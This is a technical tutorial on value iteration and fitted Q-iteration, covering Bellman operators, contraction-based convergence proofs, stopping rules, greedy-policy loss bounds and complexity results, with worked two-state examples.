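# Value iteration and its fitted versions: when Bellman updates converge and when they diverge

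## What is value iteration, and what problem does it solve?

Value iteration is an algorithm for planning a long sequence of decisions. Given the situations that can arise, the choices available in each, and the reward and next situation that follow from each choice, it computes how much reward the best possible behaviour would collect from every starting point. The best choice in each situation can then be found by looking one step ahead. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed the idea in the 1950s as part of dynamic programming, his theory of multi-stage decisions, for problems such as managing stock and replacing worn machinery. Many algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from reward, are approximate versions of value iteration.

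### States, policies and values

Formally, the problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, and with probability p(s′, r | s, a) it receives reward r and moves to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat this Markov condition as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, meaning that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

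One example is a car-rental business with two sites. The state is the number of cars at each site at the end of the day, up to 20 per site. The action is how many cars to move overnight, up to five, at $2 a car. Each rental earns $10, and the numbers of rental requests and returns are random.

A much smaller problem is enough to show how value iteration works. It has two states, A and B, and γ = 0.9. In A the agent can "stay", which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in A, or "go", which gives a reward of 0 and moves it to B. In B the agent has no choice to make. It stays there forever and receives a reward of 2 at every step.

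A policy is a rule for acting. It gives, for each state s, the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a. What the agent wants to maximise is the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

An agent that always stays in A earns a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that goes to B collects nothing on the first step and 2 on every step after that. Those rewards are worth 20 from B onwards, and so 0.9 × 20 = 18 from A. Going is better, even though its immediate reward is smaller. For a general discount factor γ, staying is worth 1/(1 − γ) and going is worth 2γ/(1 − γ), so going is better only when γ is above one half.

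Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity the effective horizon, because it sets the time scale over which future rewards still count. At γ = 0.9, it is 10 steps.

The value function of a policy π, written V^π(s), is the expected return from starting in s and following π. Its companion Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from starting in s, taking action a once, and following π after that. In the two-state problem V(B) is 20 whatever the agent does in A, and the rest depends on the policy:

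| What the policy does in A | V(A) | Q(A, stay) | Q(A, go) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always stays | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| tosses a fair coin | 17.27 | 16.55 | 18 |
| always goes | 18 | 17.2 | 18 |

V⋆(s) is the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q⋆(s, a) is the highest value that any policy can achieve after taking action a in s. In a finite problem, a single policy can attain V⋆ in every state.

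A policy is greedy with respect to a value function if in every state it takes only actions that look best after one step of lookahead. With Q, we can find a greedy action by comparing Q(s, a) across actions. With only V, we also need the transition probabilities to work out where each action leads, which is why methods that learn from experience often work with Q.

When γ < 1, a policy is optimal exactly when it is greedy with respect to its own Q-function. Sutton and Barto use this fact without fully proving it, and Flemming (2024) gives a proof in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*. In the table, the policy that stays is not optimal, because its own Q-function is 18 for going and 10 for staying. The policy that goes is optimal, because its Q-function is 18 for going and 17.2 for staying.

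The condition on γ matters because, without discounting, a policy that is greedy with respect to Q⋆ may not be optimal. Flemming gives the example of a corridor of three cells with no discounting and a single reward of 1 for reaching the last cell. The last cell is still reachable after any action, so every action has an optimal value of 1 and every policy is greedy with respect to Q⋆, including one that moves back and forth between the first two cells forever and earns nothing.

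### The Bellman equations and the Bellman operator

The return has a simple recursive structure: it is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Taking expectations under a fixed policy π turns this into the Bellman equation for π:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ V^π(s′) ]

Each state has one such equation. For the coin-tossing policy, the equation at A is V(A) = ½ (1 + 0.9 V(A)) + ½ (0.9 × 20), which simplifies to 0.55 V(A) = 9.5 and gives the 17.27 in the table. With a fixed policy the equations are linear, so a computer can solve them directly if the problem is not too large.

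An optimal policy does not average over actions; it takes the best one. Its value function satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V⋆(s) = max_a Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ V⋆(s′) ]

The version for Q puts the maximum inside, over the next action:

Q⋆(s, a) = Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ max_{a′} Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

When γ < 1, each of these equations has exactly one solution. But the maximum makes them nonlinear, so the direct method for linear systems doesn't apply. Trying every policy is also impractical, because a problem with n states and k actions has kⁿ deterministic policies, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 states and two actions.

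The way round this is to treat the right-hand side of the equation as an operation that one can carry out on any function at all. Let f be any assignment of numbers to states, whether or not it is the value function of some policy. For a fixed policy the Bellman operator T^π produces the new function

(T^π f)(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ f(s′) ]

and for the best action the Bellman operator T produces

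(T f)(s) = max_a Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ f(s′) ]

The same construction works for functions of state-action pairs. The maps with and without a fixed policy are both called the Bellman operator and often written T, so readers have to tell from context which one is meant. The function Tf is called the Bellman image of f.

In this notation, the Bellman equation for a policy is V^π = T^π V^π, and the optimality equation is V⋆ = T V⋆. Each value function is a fixed point of its operator, meaning that the operator leaves it unchanged. Let f be the value function of the policy that always stays, which is 10 at A and 20 at B. Applying that policy's operator to f gives 10 and 20 again. Applying the best-action operator T gives max(1 + 0.9 × 10, 0.9 × 20) = 18 at A and 20 at B. Since T changes f, f is not optimal.

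### From policy iteration to value iteration

Sutton and Barto derive value iteration from a slower method, policy iteration, which Ronald Howard devised in 1960. Policy iteration alternates between policy evaluation, which computes V^π for the current policy π, and policy improvement, which replaces π with the greedy policy for V^π.

The improvement step never lowers the value of any state. Taking one greedy action and then following the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. By the same comparison one step later, taking two greedy actions before returning to the old policy is at least as good as taking one, and the argument repeats for any number of greedy actions. With discounting, the part of the return that depends on the old policy shrinks to zero as that number grows, leaving the value of the greedy policy. If the greedy policy is no better than the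 old one in any state, then V^π already satisfies the optimality equation and the old policy is optimal. This must happen eventually in a finite problem, because there are finitely many policies.

In the two-state problem, policy iteration reaches the optimal policy after one improvement. Evaluating "stay" shows that going is worth 18 and staying 10, so the policy switches to "go", and the next evaluation leads to no further change. In the car-rental problem, policy iteration starts from the policy of never moving a car and reaches the optimal policy after four improvements.

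Policy evaluation takes most of the computation in policy iteration. The usual method starts from any function V₀ and repeatedly applies the update V_{k+1} = T^π V_k. One pass over all the states is called a sweep. The sequence reaches V^π exactly only in the limit, so each round of policy iteration contains a long inner computation.

Most of that computation may be wasted. Sutton and Barto show this on a four-by-four grid where each move costs 1 until the agent reaches one of two terminal corners, and where the policy to evaluate picks directions at random. The true values of that policy run from −14 to −22. After three sweeps the estimates are still between −2.4 and −3.0, nowhere near the truth, yet the greedy policy for those estimates is already optimal. Further sweeps sharpen the numbers and do not change a single decision. (The grid is undiscounted, and other problems will not always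 be so kind.)

So one can cut evaluation short, and value iteration is what remains if one cuts it to a single sweep. Suppose the current estimate is V_k. The greedy policy for V_k takes, in each state, the action that maximises the expected value of r + γ V_k(s′). One evaluation sweep for that policy, starting from V_k, replaces the value of s by exactly this expectation for exactly this action, in other words by the maximum. Improvement and evaluation merge into one line:

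V_{k+1}(s) = max_a Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ V_k(s′) ]

Value iteration repeatedly computes V_{k+1} = T V_k, where T is the Bellman optimality operator. Each update evaluates the right-hand side of the optimality equation using the old values and stores the result as the new ones. The algorithm keeps no explicit policy, and V_k need not be the value function of any policy and usually is not. When γ < 1, the sequence converges to V⋆ from any starting function. In practice, a program stops once a sweep changes no value by more than some small threshold, then returns the greedy policy for the final values.

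Chen and colleagues write the same algorithm for state-action pairs as Q_k = T Q_{k−1}. Intermediate methods do several evaluation sweeps between improvements, and Sutton and Barto report that these often converge faster than value iteration, which does only one.

The update appears in Bellman's *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), which starts from what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to. From this he derived functional equations of the form f = T(f), and he proposed to solve them by computing f_{n+1} = T(f_n) from an initial guess, which he called "approximation in function space". He thought it might be wiser to approximate policies directly, since the policy is what one wants in the end and the successive values would then never decrease.

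Three years later, *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) applied the recurrence to a machine that wears out. At each stage the operator can carry on producing, inspect a part, or replace it, and the chance of a breakdown depends on how many items the machine has made since each part was last inspected. The function f_N(i) is the best expected total over N stages from state i, and it is computed from f_{N−1} by maximizing over decisions. Similarly, in value iteration, if the starting function is zero everywhere, V_k(s) is the most an agent can expect to collect from s when only k steps remain.

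Bellman's 1957 recurrence has no discount factor, and its values do not converge. He proved that if every state can follow every other with at least some fixed positive probability, the N-step value f_N(i) grows in proportion to N, at the same rate for every starting state. With a discount factor γ < 1, each further step adds less than the one before, and the values converge.

### Estimates built on estimates

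Each update of value iteration computes a new estimate for one state from the current estimates for the states that can follow it. Sutton and Barto call this bootstrapping. Monte Carlo methods instead run a policy many times from a state and average the observed returns. They don't use estimates of other states' values, so an error in one state's estimate doesn't spread to the others.

With bootstrapping, an error in one state's estimate can spread to the estimates of other states. Suppose the current estimates in the two-state problem are 10 for A and 15 for B, where the true optimal values are 18 and 20. The update at A stores the larger of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for staying and 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 for going. Going is the right choice and the arithmetic is exact, but the result is 4.5 too low, only because the estimate for B was 5 too low.

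In the exact method, the starting guess is the only source of such errors. But the exact method keeps a separate number for every state, which is impractical for large problems. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, so a single sweep at a million updates per second would take about three million years. Programs for problems of that size store an approximation with far fewer adjustable numbers, and each update then also builds on the approximation's errors.

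### Two ways to measure error

Whether errors shrink or grow between updates can depend on how we measure them. Suppose the estimates are 15 at A and 19 at B, so the errors are 3 and 1.

The sup norm of the error is the largest absolute error over all states, which is 3 here. A bound in the sup norm limits the error in every state, including those the agent rarely visits.

The weighted L2 norm is the root of the mean squared error, with states weighted by some distribution ν:

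‖e‖_ν = √( Σ_s ν(s) e(s)² )

With equal weights on A and B, the weighted L2 norm is √((9 + 1)/2), or about 2.24. Sutton and Barto use the weights to express how much accuracy matters in each state, and often set them to the fraction of time the policy spends there. In practice the weights tend to come from the data. If nine tenths of the data come from B, the same two errors have a weighted L2 norm of about 1.34, while the sup norm is still 3.

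The weighted L2 norm never exceeds the sup norm, but it can be far smaller. Suppose B has no error and A has an error of 3, so the sup norm is 3. The weighted L2 norm is 0.3 if A has a weight of 0.01, and 0 if A has a weight of zero. The difference matters for value iteration because the standard convergence proof uses the sup norm, while least-squares fitting minimises the weighted L2 norm of the error.

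## Why does exact value iteration converge, and how fast?

Exact value iteration converges because every sweep shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. This follows from a property of the Bellman operator T. For any two functions f and g on the states,

‖Tf − Tg‖ ≤ γ ‖f − g‖

where ‖·‖ is the sup norm. A map that brings any two inputs closer by at least a fixed factor below one is a contraction.

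### The contraction proof

Let D be ‖f − g‖, so f and g differ by at most D in any state. For any state s, we compare the values the update computes from f and from g.

Start with a single action a. The update computes the expected value of r + γ f(s′), or of r + γ g(s′). The rewards are the same in both, so they cancel when we subtract, which leaves

γ Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ f(s′) − g(s′) ]

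This is γ times an average of differences that are each at most D, so the two results differ by at most γD.

The operator then takes the maximum over actions, and the best action under f may not be the best action under g. This does no harm, because a maximum is non-expansive: if every number in a list moves by at most c, the largest number in the list also moves by at most c. In symbols,

| max_a x_a − max_a y_a | ≤ max_a | x_a − y_a |

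To see why, suppose max x is the larger maximum and action b attains it. Since max y is at least y_b, the difference x_b − max y is at most x_b − y_b, which is one of the terms on the right.

Since s was arbitrary, Tf and Tg differ by at most γD in every state. The same argument, with an average over actions in place of the maximum, shows that the operator T^π for a fixed policy is also a contraction. For functions of state-action pairs, the proof is the same with the two steps in the opposite order.

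The earlier estimates of 10 for A and 15 for B had a largest error of 8. One update reduces it to 4.5, below the inequality's upper bound of 7.2.

Bertsekas (2022), in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, credits the contraction theory to Eric Denardo, who published it in 1967. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1994), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, already called the contraction inequality "well known and easy to check."

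### One fixed point and a geometric rate

Convergence then follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem, which holds for contractions in general. If the first sweep changes the estimates by at most d, the second changes them by at most γd, the third by at most γ²d, and so on. These changes have a finite sum, so the estimates converge to a limit, and T leaves that limit unchanged. T has no other fixed point, because it would have to bring the two closer together while leaving both unchanged.

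Let W be the fixed point of T. For any policy π, the average over actions is at most the value of the best action, so T^π W ≤ TW = W in every state. T^π also preserves order, meaning that higher values for the next states never lower the result. Applying it repeatedly therefore gives (T^π)^k W ≤ W for every k. The left side converges to V^π, so V^π ≤ W for every policy. The greedy policy for W satisfies T^π W = W, so its value is W. Hence W = V⋆, and this policy is optimal.

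The order-preserving property matters here as much as the contraction. *Contractive Models*, a chapter of Bertsekas's book, gives an example of a contraction without it. Translated to rewards, state 2 can choose between a value of 0 and a value of −B, while state 1 can either collect 1 per step forever or receive −γ times the value of state 2. With γ = 0.9 and B = 20, the fixed point gives state 1 a value of 10, but state 1 can get 18 if state 2 makes its worse choice. This cannot happen in a Markov decision process, where lowering the value of a state's successors never raises the value of the state itself.

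Since T leaves V⋆ where it is, the contraction inequality gives the rate directly:

‖V_k − V⋆‖ ≤ γ^k ‖V₀ − V⋆‖

Each extra decimal digit of accuracy takes about 22 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 230 at γ = 0.99 and 2,300 at γ = 0.999, or roughly 2.3 times the effective horizon.

Sutton and Barto state without proof that an optimal policy exists, that the optimality equation has a unique solution, and that value iteration converges. Flemming proves the first two. His uniqueness proof uses the same inequality for maxima, but he proves existence with Zorn's lemma instead, which lets him avoid norms.

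### The two-state problem from zero

Value iteration starts from V₀ = 0. The first sweep gives A a value of 1, since staying has a reward of 1 and going has a reward of 0, and it gives B a value of 2. In the second sweep, staying in A is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and going to B is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. In the third, going is better, at 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42, compared with 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 for staying.

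| Sweeps | V(A) | V(B) | Largest error | Greedy action in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | stay |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 18 | stay |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 16.2 | go |
| 3 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 14.58 | go |
| 4 | 4.88 | 6.88 | 13.12 | go |
| 73 | 17.99 | 19.99 | 0.009 | go |
| limit | 18 | 20 | 0 | go |

After k sweeps, the largest error is exactly 20 × 0.9^k. State B leads only to itself, so each sweep multiplies its error by exactly 0.9, and the general bound therefore cannot be improved. Getting every value to within 0.01 takes 73 sweeps, but the greedy policy is already optimal after two, when the estimates are still about 16 too low.

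### When to stop

The error bound is no use as a stopping rule, because it depends on V⋆. But a program can measure how much a sweep changes the estimates. If the latest sweep changed no value by more than d, the next will change none by more than γd, the one after by at most γ²d, and so on. All the changes still to come add up to at most γd/(1 − γ), so

‖V_{k+1} − V⋆‖ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · ‖V_{k+1} − V_k‖

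To guarantee an accuracy of ε, the program should stop once no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ)/γ in a sweep. In the two-state problem this error bound is exact, and a target of 0.01 again gives 73 sweeps.

Sutton and Barto's program stops when the largest change in a sweep falls below a threshold θ, which they describe only as a small number that determines the accuracy. The remaining error can be larger than θ. With θ = 0.01, the program stops on the two-state problem after 52 sweeps, when the largest error is 0.083, more than eight times θ. At γ = 0.99, the error can be 99 times the largest change in the last sweep.

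### What a greedy policy can lose

What one usually wants is the policy. Suppose f is within ε of V⋆ in every state, and π is greedy for f, so that T^π f = Tf. *Contractive Models* bounds the loss in two steps. First, one step of π followed by optimal behaviour is nearly optimal:

‖T^π V⋆ − V⋆‖ ≤ ‖T^π V⋆ − T^π f‖ + ‖Tf − TV⋆‖ ≤ 2γε

The agent then follows π forever, and can lose this much at every step. Discounted, the losses add up to

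‖V^π − V⋆‖ ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, the greedy policy's value can be 18 times as far from optimal as the value estimates were. A two-state example attains the bound. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of −2γε or move to state 2 for a reward of 0. State 2 gives a reward of 0 at every step, and the agent never leaves it. Both states have a true value of 0. Suppose the estimates are ε for state 1 and −ε for state 2. The estimated value of staying is −2γε + γε = −γε, the same as that of moving. If the greedy policy breaks the tie by staying, it receives −2γε at every step, so its value in state 1 is −2γε/(1 − γ).

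Let π be greedy for V_k and let d be the change that the next sweep makes. By the argument behind the stopping rule, both V⋆ and V^π lie within γd/(1 − γ) of V_{k+1}, so π loses at most 2γd/(1 − γ). This is a better way to certify a policy than bounding the value error and multiplying it by 2γ/(1 − γ), because the result has one factor of 1/(1 − γ) instead of two.

### Why the policy settles before the values

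A finite problem has finitely many policies, so there is a smallest loss among those that are not optimal. Once the bound on the greedy policy's loss drops below that value, the greedy policy must be optimal, and it remains optimal after every later sweep. Value iteration therefore finds an optimal policy after finitely many sweeps, though the values may never be exact. This argument can greatly overestimate the number of sweeps needed. In the two-state problem, going is worth 0.8 more than staying under the optimal values, and a sup-norm argument guarantees the right choice only once the value error is below 0.8/(2γ), or 0.44, which takes 37 sweeps.

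The actual number is two because most of the error doesn't affect the choice of action. From the third sweep on, the estimates for A and B are too low by exactly the same amount, and adding a constant to every value doesn't change how the actions rank. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) builds on this by splitting the error into a shift common to all values and a remainder. Each update multiplies the common shift by exactly γ. The remainder can shrink faster, and the policy is optimal once the remainder is less than half the smallest gap in value between the best action and a worse one.

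How much faster than the rate γ value iteration converges depends on how well the transitions mix the states. Lee shows that the general guarantee is no better than γ if some deterministic policy keeps the agent in separate parts of the problem, depending on where it starts, or makes it cycle with a fixed period. The two-state problem has such a policy, because an agent that always stays never leaves A. But the guarantee covers any order of policies, and value iteration drops that policy after two sweeps, so it may converge faster than the guarantee implies.

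A stopping rule can also ignore a shift common to all states. Feinberg and He (2020), in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*, analyse a rule based on the span of the latest change, which is the largest change in any state minus the smallest. If a sweep raises every value by between m and M, later sweeps raise every value by a total of between γm/(1 − γ) and γM/(1 − γ). The greedy policy's value is also at least γm/(1 − γ) above the values after that sweep, so it is at most γ(M − m)/(1 − γ) below optimal.

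In the two-state problem, the first four sweeps change the values by (1, 2), (0.9, 1.8), (1.52, 1.62) and (1.458, 1.458). The last change is equal in both states, so its span is zero, which proves that the policy is optimal after four sweeps. The sup-norm rule needs 79 sweeps to guarantee a loss of at most 0.01. For the same target and rewards, Feinberg and He's worst-case bound for their own rule is 66 sweeps. That bound improves when the transitions overlap. If every two state-action pairs share at least a tenth of their next-state probability, each sweep at γ = 0.9 shrinks the span to at most 0.81 times its previous value.

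### Updating states in any order

So far, every sweep has computed all the new values from the old ones, which takes two arrays. Sutton and Barto's program overwrites the values in a single array, so later updates in a sweep use the new values. They report that this usually converges faster. Lee and Ryu (2023), in *Accelerating Value Iteration with Anchoring*, cite the classical result that a full in-place sweep, also called a Gauss–Seidel sweep, is a γ-contraction with the same fixed point as T. The stopping rule therefore still applies.

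The order of the updates can matter. If the two-state program updates B before A, A reaches 3.42 after two sweeps instead of three. If it updates A first, nothing changes. In either order, B's error is multiplied by 0.9 each sweep.

Value iteration doesn't need to update states in full sweeps. Suppose no state has an error above D. By the contraction proof, updating a state leaves it with an error of at most γD, and later updates cannot push the error back above γD. So once the program has updated every state at least once, in any order, all the errors are at most γD. The same argument then applies with γD in place of D. Asynchronous value iteration therefore converges as long as it keeps updating every state. Bertsekas published this method in 1982 and 1983, originally for processors that work in parallel without a common clock. It also lets a program spend most of its updates on the states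 that matter for good behaviour, which helps when even one full sweep would take too much computation.

### Problems that end instead of discounting

Without discounting, the contraction proof gives a factor of 1, which guarantees nothing. In a problem that ends, termination can take the place of discounting. Suppose that every policy eventually reaches the end with probability one, and let w(s) be the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes from s. Whatever the agent does in s, the expected w of the next state is at most w(s) − 1. Now measure errors in a weighted sup norm, which divides the error in each state by w(s) before taking the largest. If this norm is D, the error in s after an update is at most

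D (w(s) − 1) ≤ (1 − 1/w_max) D w(s)

so T is a contraction with the factor 1 − 1/w_max, where w_max is the largest of the w(s). The same calculation works for evaluating one policy. On Sutton and Barto's four-by-four grid the random policy takes between 14 and 22 moves on average, so the factor is 21/22, or about 0.955. Discounting fits the same formula. It is equivalent to ending the problem with probability 1 − γ at every step, which makes w equal to 1/(1 − γ) everywhere and the factor equal to γ.

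Bertsekas calls a policy proper if it reaches the terminal state with probability one from every state, and improper otherwise. A policy's Bellman operator is a contraction in a weighted sup norm exactly when the policy is proper. Improper policies are common. On the grid, for example, the agent can walk into a wall forever. Value iteration still converges there because each wasted move adds 1 to the total cost, so never finishing has infinite cost.

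Value iteration can fail to find the correct values when rewards are not discounted and moving carries no penalty. In Flemming's three-cell corridor, the only reward is 1 for reaching the last cell, and any function that gives the first two cells the same value c ≥ 1 solves the optimality equation. Value iteration reaches the correct values, 1 and 1, in two sweeps if it starts from zero, but if it starts from 5 and 5, it stays there.

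### How much computation it takes

One sweep sums over all possible next states for every state-action pair, which takes about S × N operations for S states and N state-action pairs. The number of sweeps needed to reach a given accuracy grows like 1/(1 − γ), up to a logarithmic factor.

Finding an exactly optimal policy can take far longer. Feinberg and Huang (2013), in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, give an example with three states. In state 1 the agent can move to state 3, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, for a discounted value of γ/(1 − γ). Or it can take an immediate reward of γ/(1 − γ) · (1 − e^(−M)), where M > 0, and move to state 2, which gives no reward. The second option is always slightly worse. But after j sweeps from zero, value iteration estimates the value of moving to state 3 as only γ(1 − γ^j)/(1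 − γ), which exceeds the immediate reward only when j > M/(−ln γ). At γ = 0.9 that takes 95 sweeps for M = 10 and 9,492 for M = 1,000, and M can be arbitrarily large.

An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however long the numbers in the problem are. Feinberg and Huang's example shows that value iteration is not strongly polynomial, even at a fixed discount factor. Paul Tseng (1990) proved a weaker bound that also depends on the number of bits needed to write the problem down. The example is consistent with this bound because telling its two rewards apart takes about 1.4M bits. Sutton and Barto say that dynamic programming finds an optimal policy in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, if one ignores "a few technical details". For value iteration, those details include the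 dependence on the problem's length in bits.

The example is less worrying in practice than it sounds. For M = 10, the wrong choice lowers the value by 0.0004 out of 9. Feinberg and He show that for a fixed discount factor, reward scale and tolerance, value iteration finds a nearly optimal policy in strongly polynomial time.

Yinyu Ye proved that policy iteration, which evaluates each policy exactly, is strongly polynomial at a fixed discount factor. That guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that Howard's version, which switches every state to its greedy action at once, can need exponentially many rounds even when all transitions are deterministic and each state has at most two actions. Dantzig's rule, a variant from linear programming, is strongly polynomial on deterministic problems for any discount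 factor.

Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, use approximate methods such as value iteration to get exact answers. No accuracy target computed from the problem's size and discount factor is known to guarantee that approximate values reveal an optimal policy. But if a given policy is not optimal, a moderately accurate solution and some exact policy evaluations are enough to identify one of its actions that no optimal policy uses. Their algorithm deletes that action and repeats, at most about N times. Picking the policy at random each time removes more actions per round on average and cuts the number of rounds to roughly S. The fastest approximate solvers they use include a version of value iteration that estimates expected next values by sampling. Up to logarithmic factors, it takes S × N + √S × N/(1 − γ)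 operations, compared with S × N/(1 − γ) for ordinary value iteration.

### Can the iteration itself be faster?

Lee and Ryu keep the exact update but pull each result back towards the starting point:

U_k = β_k U₀ + (1 − β_k) T U_{k−1}

Anchoring uses a weight β_k = 1/(1 + γ^(−2) + … + γ^(−2k)) that shrinks as k grows. It makes the Bellman error ‖TU − U‖, the quantity used in stopping rules, fall faster. For evaluating a policy at γ = 0.99, the bound on this error after 100 sweeps is 0.022 times the initial distance to the solution, compared with 0.73 times for ordinary value iteration.

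It doesn't bring the values closer to V⋆ any faster. Lee and Ryu's guarantee on the distance to V⋆ is slightly worse than the ordinary one, by a constant factor. In the example above, the stopping rule gives a distance bound of 2.2 times the initial error for a Bellman error of 0.022, which is worse than doing no sweeps.

They also show why no similar method can do much better. In a long chain where each state leads to the one before it and the only reward is at the near end, each update spreads the reward's effect one state further. After k updates from zero, any method that only combines earlier update results still gives a value of 0 to a state whose true value is γ^k. Such methods therefore can't improve on the rate γ^k for the distance to V⋆, and they can't beat the anchored method's Bellman error by more than a factor of 4. This limit doesn't apply to policy iteration because it solves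 for the values of all states at once.

Anchoring helps most at γ = 1. Suppose two states lead to each other and there are no rewards. Starting from values of 1 and 0, ordinary value iteration swaps them forever. The first anchored step averages (1, 0) with (0, 1) and gives (½, ½), which is a fixed point. More generally, Lee and Ryu prove that if a fixed point exists and the first update does not lower any value, the anchored method converges and its Bellman error falls like 1/k.

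When an undiscounted problem never ends, the total reward usually grows without limit, so the natural goal is to maximize the average reward per step. The differences between states' values can still settle. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) proves that their span converges geometrically, with or without discounting, if the optimal policy eventually leads into a single group of states and doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period. Without such a condition, *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that anchoring gives a rate of 1/k. It also proves a matching lower bound for problems in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

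## How do learned value functions imitate value iteration?

Exact value iteration needs the transition probabilities and a separate number for every state. A program that learns from experience usually has only a record of transitions, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. It also usually can't store a number for every state, and can represent only the functions in some class F, such as weighted sums of a few features or the functions a neural network of a given size can compute. It can still imitate value iteration, because least-squares regression on the record estimates the Bellman image.

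### A Bellman update as a regression

Let f be any function of state-action pairs. For each recorded transition, the program computes a target

y = r + γ max_{a′} f(s′, a′)

While f stays fixed, the target is random only because the reward and the next state are random. Its mean, given s and a, is

E[y | s, a] = Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ max_{a′} f(s′, a′) ] = (Tf)(s, a)

So each transition gives a noisy but unbiased measurement of the Bellman image at one state-action pair. Regression then recovers the mean from the measurements. Let ν be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. For any function g,

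E[(g(s, a) − y)²] = ‖g − Tf‖²_ν + E_ν[Var(y | s, a)]

The cross term is zero because y − Tf averages to zero at every pair. The last term is the noise in the targets, which doesn't depend on g. Minimising the squared error over all functions therefore gives Tf. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) bases its account of fitted methods on this identity.

For example, suppose a state-action pair gives no reward and leads with equal probability to states whose values under f are 10 and 20. With γ = 0.9, the targets are 9 and 18, with mean 13.5. Predicting 13.5 gives a mean squared error of 20.25, all of it due to the random transition. Predicting 14.5 raises the error to 21.25.

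The identity depends on keeping f fixed while g varies. If the program put g into the target as well, the noise term would depend on g. Chen and Jiang (2019) show in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that the minimisation would then penalise functions whose next-state values vary a lot, even correct ones.

The identity is another reason why learning methods that look for the best action use Q. For a function f of states alone, the Bellman operator takes the maximum outside the average, so (Tf)(s) is the largest of several means, and no single transition gives an unbiased estimate of it. For a fixed policy there is no maximum, so the regression also works for V if the actions in the data come from that policy.

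### Fitted iteration

Now restrict g to F. By the same identity, the best fit is the member of F closest to Tf in the weighted L2 norm. Writing Π for this fitting step, the iteration becomes

f_{k+1} = Π T f_k

Fitted Q-iteration carries this out on a fixed set of transitions. It starts from some f₀ in F, uses f₀ to compute a target for every transition, fits a new function to the targets by least squares, and repeats with the new function. It returns the greedy policy for the last fit. Damien Ernst and colleagues published the method in 2005 with regression trees, and Martin Riedmiller used neural networks in the same year. For a fixed policy π, the target uses the value of π's next action instead of the maximum over actions, and the method is usually called fitted Q-evaluation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the scheme as repeated supervised learning with moving labels,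 because each fit changes the targets for the next.

### Where the imitation can go wrong

A practical program departs from exact value iteration in three ways:

- The data are finite. With 100 transitions from the pair in the example above, the average target has a standard error of 0.45 around the correct 13.5.
- The minimisation may be incomplete. The squared error of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights, and training stops after some number of gradient steps.
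- The class is restricted. Even a perfect fit to unlimited data returns ΠTf, which may differ from Tf.

More data and more computation reduce the first two errors. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, show how much accuracy each fit needs when the class is a full table. If e_k is the sup-norm distance to Q⋆ after k rounds and η_k is the expected error of the next fit, then on average

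e_{k+1} ≤ γ e_k + η_k

Early fits can be crude, because e_k is large and the contraction shrinks it by more than the fitting error adds. Later fits must be more accurate, and the values converge to Q⋆ if the errors η_k have a finite sum. Weissmann and colleagues prove that a program should multiply the number of gradient steps per target by about γ^(−2/3) each round, a 7% increase at γ = 0.9. Keeping the number constant requires more samples by a logarithmic factor.

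For general function classes, Kakade and Sun, in *Fitted Q Iteration*, bound the loss of the final policy by three terms. The first decays geometrically with the number of rounds, and the second decays with the number of transitions. The third comes from restricting the function class F. It measures how badly F represents Bellman images, and more rounds or more data don't reduce it.

In the idealised population-level setting, with infinite data and exact minimisation, the algorithm is the deterministic iteration f_{k+1} = ΠTf_k. For a given decision problem, any remaining failure must come from F or from the weighting ν, which determines the member of F that is closest to Tf_k.

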